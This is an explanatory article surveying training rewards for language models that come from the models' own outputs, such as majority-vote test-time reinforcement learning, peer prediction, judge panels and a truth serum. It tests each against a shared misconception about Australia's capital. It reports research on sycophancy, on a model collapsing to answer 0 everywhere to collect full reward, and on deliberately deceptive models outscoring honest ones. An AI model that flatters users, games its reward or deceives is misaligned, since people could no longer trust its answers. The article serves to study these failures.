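Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed an early version of this reward in *TTRL*. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common one serves as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. Training then makes the rewarded answer more likely.

On the Australian question, Sydney would almost always win the vote. If each round of training tripled the odds of the rewarded answer, Sydney's probability would rise from 70% to 87.5%, then 95.5%, then 98.4%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the answer a model gives most often at first ends up with a probability of 1, whether or not it is true. Sampling agreement would then be 100% for both right and wrong answers, so it could no longer help to tell them apart.

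When a model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the majority vote more likely to choose it, as Condorcet's jury theorem implies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can generally identify such errors without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority looks just like a decisive right one. Their training method deals only with labels that are wrong because of an unlucky draw of samples.

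According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this kind of training should help as long as the majority answer is more accurate than a single answer. That condition fails on the Australian question, where a single answer is right 30% of the time and the majority answer among many samples is almost never right.

### Gains in mathematics

Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, and many of the gains are large. These are some of the results from Zuo and colleagues, who trained each model on a test's questions without their answers and then measured its accuracy on the same test:

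| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains on GPQA are much smaller, and one model got slightly worse. Part of the reason may be that GPQA questions have four options, while a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can be any number. Suppose 15% of samples for a mathematics problem give the most common wrong answer, 10% give the right answer, and the other 75% give many different wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong label, but those 75% still correctly get a reward of 0. If a question has only two options, a wrong label gives every sample the wrong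 reward.

Some models end up more accurate than their own initial majority, which scattered errors can't fully explain. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, traced this to the way training combines many questions in one update. In the models they measured, a question's own samples caused less than 1% of the change in its answers, and the other questions in the batch caused the rest. In one model's first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and they estimate that the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

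Wrong labels cancel out in this way only if they push the model in unrelated directions. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed rewards by a shared rule, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the update lost that direction. They predict that majority rewards will fail on widely held misconceptions for the same reason, although their experiments cover only mathematics. Krestnikov found a similar difference in pretraining, where a model kept some preference for the truth when the errors were random but not when they followed a single false rule.

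Rewarding the most common answer would probably work badly for questions about US state capitals. If most samples named each state's largest city, the wrong rewards would all strengthen that habit. A single misconception among unrelated questions would do less damage, but training on the other questions might not help correct it. Learning the capital of France doesn't help a model find Australia's in the way that solving one equation can teach it a method for solving another.

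### Collapses and lost minorities

A model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that did this after 846 training steps on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel. All its samples agreed, so they all got the maximum reward.

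*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on majority votes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this usually happens when rewards come only from a model's own outputs, including rewards for confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method tested, and when it fell depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. Training on a small set of questions avoided the decline.

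A model's average accuracy can rise during training even as its accuracy on many individual problems falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through training in three models. Only 0.7% of the problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. In the weakest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell on about 54% of the MATH-500 problems, but gains on other problems raised its overall score from 43.9% to 52.1%.

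In the same model, correct minority answers nearly disappeared once the leading answer to a problem had settled. The right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the leading answer was still changing from step to step, but in only 3.3% afterward. Lin, Kuai and colleagues found that accuracy rarely recovered on problems where it had fallen.

This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong majority answers on new problems became right about three times as often as chance would explain. The difference in training could explain the discrepancy. Lin, Kuai and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small, fixed set of problems, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model keeps returning to the same questions.

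One remedy is to give a small reward to any minority answer that makes up at least a quarter of the samples. On its own, this raised the Llama model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 24.1% with ordinary majority training to 27.6%. The reward could preserve the answer "Canberra" if 30% of the samples gave it, but not if only 20% did, and it would preserve a false minority answer just as well.

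### Rewarding informative answers

*Peer prediction* rewards an answer for helping to predict other answers, so an unpopular answer can earn more than a popular one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use three roles. A *source* answers the question, a *target* answers it separately, and a third model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's answer is with and without seeing the source's. The source earns

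ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer).

This is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict.

Suppose 10% of models believe the capital of Australia is Canberra and 90% believe it is Sydney. Models with similar training tend to agree, so when the source believes it is Canberra, the target does too 80% of the time. Among 100 pairs, 10 sources believe it is Canberra, and 8 of their targets agree while 2 believe it is Sydney. By symmetry, 2 of the 90 sources (2.2%) that believe it is Sydney have a target that believes it is Canberra.

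If a source that believes Canberra says so, and the expert knows these percentages, its average reward is

0.8 × ln(0.80 / 0.10) + 0.2 × ln(0.20 / 0.90) = 1.36.

If it says Sydney instead, the expert expects the wrong answer from most of its targets, and the average reward is

0.8 × ln(0.022 / 0.10) + 0.2 × ln(0.978 / 0.90) = −1.19.

The same calculation for the other sources completes the table:

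| Source believes | Source says | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 1.36 |
| Canberra | Sydney | −1.19 |
| Sydney | Sydney | 0.05 |
| Sydney | Canberra | −1.42 |

Every source does best by reporting what it believes. A majority vote would give the honest minority nothing.

But the reward favors stating a minority belief over switching to the popular answer, whether or not the belief is true. If the 10% believed the capital was Melbourne instead of Canberra, they would earn the same 1.36 for saying so and −1.19 for switching to Sydney.

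The formal guarantee has the same limit, because Qiu and colleagues define an honest report as the model's own answer, which can be wrong. They prove that honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no model can expect to gain by changing its own report while the others stay honest, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected reward. The proof assumes that all the models have the same prior probabilities. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large, varied groups of participants and experts.

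If every model believes the capital is Sydney, the expert can predict the target's answer with certainty from the start. The source then scores ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, so training does not penalize the misconception. The minority's advantage also depends on the 80% figure. If a target had the same 10% chance of answering Canberra whatever the source believed, either report would score zero on average.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a well-informed source can help even when no other source agrees with it, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make. An answer such as "Canberra, though many people think it is Sydney" could help the expert predict a target answer of "Sydney". Whether training rewards this answer depends on how the expert uses the remark about Sydney.

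### The peer prediction experiments

To test the reward, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less honest by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer scored high on peer prediction and the other scored low. The expert model that produced the scores had 0.135 billion parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as the Llama model.

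This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than rewards from a judge model that grades answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The training relies on which answers help a weak expert predict other answers, so the expert doesn't have to identify correct answers as a judge does.

The 37,079 questions came from school and university subjects, mathematics problems and reading tests, and none of the source data sets is a collection of common misconceptions. The false answers came from a model instructed to deceive, in a group where three of the four participants were honest. Unlike these false answers, a common misconception is one that the honest participants share. The same training also had little effect on Llama models that had not first been trained to deceive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that peer prediction can restore the answers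 a model would normally give, but not that it can improve on them.

Other results show how much depends on the choice of expert. This table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

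With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that an expert much weaker than the participants relies more on the source's answer, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. The method still needs some questions with known answers, because they recommend testing candidate experts on such questions to choose one.

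Peer prediction also did worst on general knowledge, the kind of question that matters most here. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between average score and average accuracy across subjects and models. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The last figure probably comes from only a few subjects, so its size means little. One possible reason for the difference between subjects is that the expert scores the whole text of an answer, usually 300 to 1,000 words. A chain of mathematical reasoning contains more text that other models will repeat than the name of a capital does.

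With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones when at least two of the four models in a group were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better with such groups.

### Paying a panel of judges

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to models that judge answers. A generator model answers questions, and several other models mark each answer right or wrong. The method adjusts how the models choose among their responses without changing their parameters.

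The method splits a batch of questions into halves and compares two judges' answers in each. It counts how often both answered "right" (*a*), how often both answered "wrong" (*d*), and how often they disagreed in each direction (*b* and *c*). It then calculates *ad* − *bc* for each half and multiplies the two results to get the reward. If *a* is 5, *d* is 3, and *b* and *c* are each 1 in both halves, each half gives 14 and the reward is 14 × 14 = 196. A judge that always answers "right" gets zero, because *d* and either *b* or *c* are zero, which makes *ad* − *bc* zero.

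Under the paper's assumptions, a judge maximizes its expected reward by being honest, whatever the others do. But an honest verdict is still only the judge's opinion. A judge would also get the same reward if it reversed all its verdicts, because each half would then give −14 instead of 14, and the product is 196 either way. Chen, Zhu and colleagues avoid this reversal by keeping each judge close to its starting behavior, which they assume is honest.

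The generator's reward comes from a majority vote of the judges. If most of them mistakenly treat Sydney as Australia's capital, the generator gets a higher reward for answering Sydney than Canberra when asked for a correct answer. A judge that recognizes the mistake can keep voting against Sydney, but the majority will outvote it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on tests of school science and academic subjects, including ARC, MMLU and GPQA. A varied panel can correct many of one model's errors in these subjects, but these results don't show what happens when the panel shares a popular false belief.

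### A truth serum against sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's habit of agreeing with the user even when it would otherwise have answered differently. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained models to avoid this using the Bayesian truth serum, which gives higher scores to answers that are more common than predicted. The researchers gave the model a true-or-false question with a user's opinion attached, and the model wrote 64 responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true", and the researchers scored it against all 64 responses, including itself.

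Before training, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed its answer 23% of the time on 100 test questions when a user stated an opinion. Training reduced this to 4%. Accuracy with these opinions present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without them fell by 2 points. The model had learned to keep its usual answers, which were mostly right, and had not gained knowledge.

The effect was weaker in the four other models that Mytsyk and colleagues trained. With an ordinary prompt, three of them changed their answers slightly more often after training. The fourth improved, but the researchers had to choose its training checkpoint by hand because the model later began giving the same answer whether or not the user stated an opinion.

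The theory doesn't fully explain the success either. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward, even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model collapse onto one answer.

The questions included world capitals and common myths, so this experiment comes closest to testing misconceptions. But the main results combine all topics, and the training targeted errors that users introduced. Mytsyk and colleagues say that if a model's own belief were wrong, the same reward would preserve the error. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with full confidence, they all score zero and training changes nothing.

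The reward could favor a correct minority answer for a while. Suppose 70% of the responses say Sydney is the capital of Australia, and in every response the model predicts that 90% of people would say so. Canberra is then three times as common as predicted and scores 0.94 in total, compared with −0.40 for Sydney. But the model is also rewarded for predicting its own responses accurately, and as its predictions move toward 70%, Canberra's advantage disappears. The reward would also favor a false answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France, if it were more common among the responses than the model predicted.

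### Rewards checked against outside evidence

All these rewards depend on what models say, whereas a program, a proof checker or a reference book can show that an answer is wrong even if every model gives it. This table compares what each reward does with the Australian question:

| Reward | Most models or samples say Sydney | All of them say Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Favors Sydney | Changes nothing |
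| Peer prediction | Favors each model's own belief | Gives no reward for the shared answer |
| Peer elicitation | Favors the verdict of most judges | Favors Sydney if the judges accept it |
| Truth serum | Favors whichever answer is more common than predicted | Changes nothing once the predictions match |
| Checked answer | Favors Canberra | Changes nothing until a sample says Canberra |

Checked rewards do modestly better in the published comparisons. Wilson and colleagues found that majority rewards and true labels moved a model in the same direction at every stage they examined, but training on true labels produced higher accuracy on new problems. In the sycophancy study, a reward for correct answers raised accuracy under pressure by 17 points, compared with 13 for the truth serum. A simpler method that trained directly on correct answers raised it by 22 points with about one-eightieth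 of the computation. These comparisons use questions that models often get right. The difference should be much larger on misconceptions, where rewards for agreement and for truth favor opposite answers, but no published study appears to have compared the rewards on questions where a poll had shown the consensus to be wrong.

Outside evidence doesn't always require people to write an answer key. He and colleagues describe rewards based on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, a model may struggle to solve an equation but can easily substitute a proposed solution back into it. In their early tests, a reward of this kind kept improving a model without the usual collapse. A model has no similar way to check the capital of Australia, which it has to look up.

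He and colleagues also count ordinary text as an outside source, because a developer can hide part of a passage and reward the model for predicting it. This keeps the model from being rewarded against its own standard, but as in pretraining, the passage may repeat a popular error.

The source of an answer key matters more than its overall error rate. Wilson and colleagues show that reversing each reward at random with a probability of 30% shrinks the average update to 40% of its size (1 − 2 × 0.3) without changing its direction. Occasional typing errors in a key would therefore do little harm, but a key written by people who share the popular belief could teach the model their mistakes even if it contained far fewer errors.

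Even with a perfect answer key, training can reward only answers that the model produces. If the model answers "Canberra" 1% of the time, the chance that this answer appears at least once in 64 samples is 47%. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%, so in most rounds of training every sample would get the same reward of zero. Developers who already have the right answer can avoid this by training the model on it directly.
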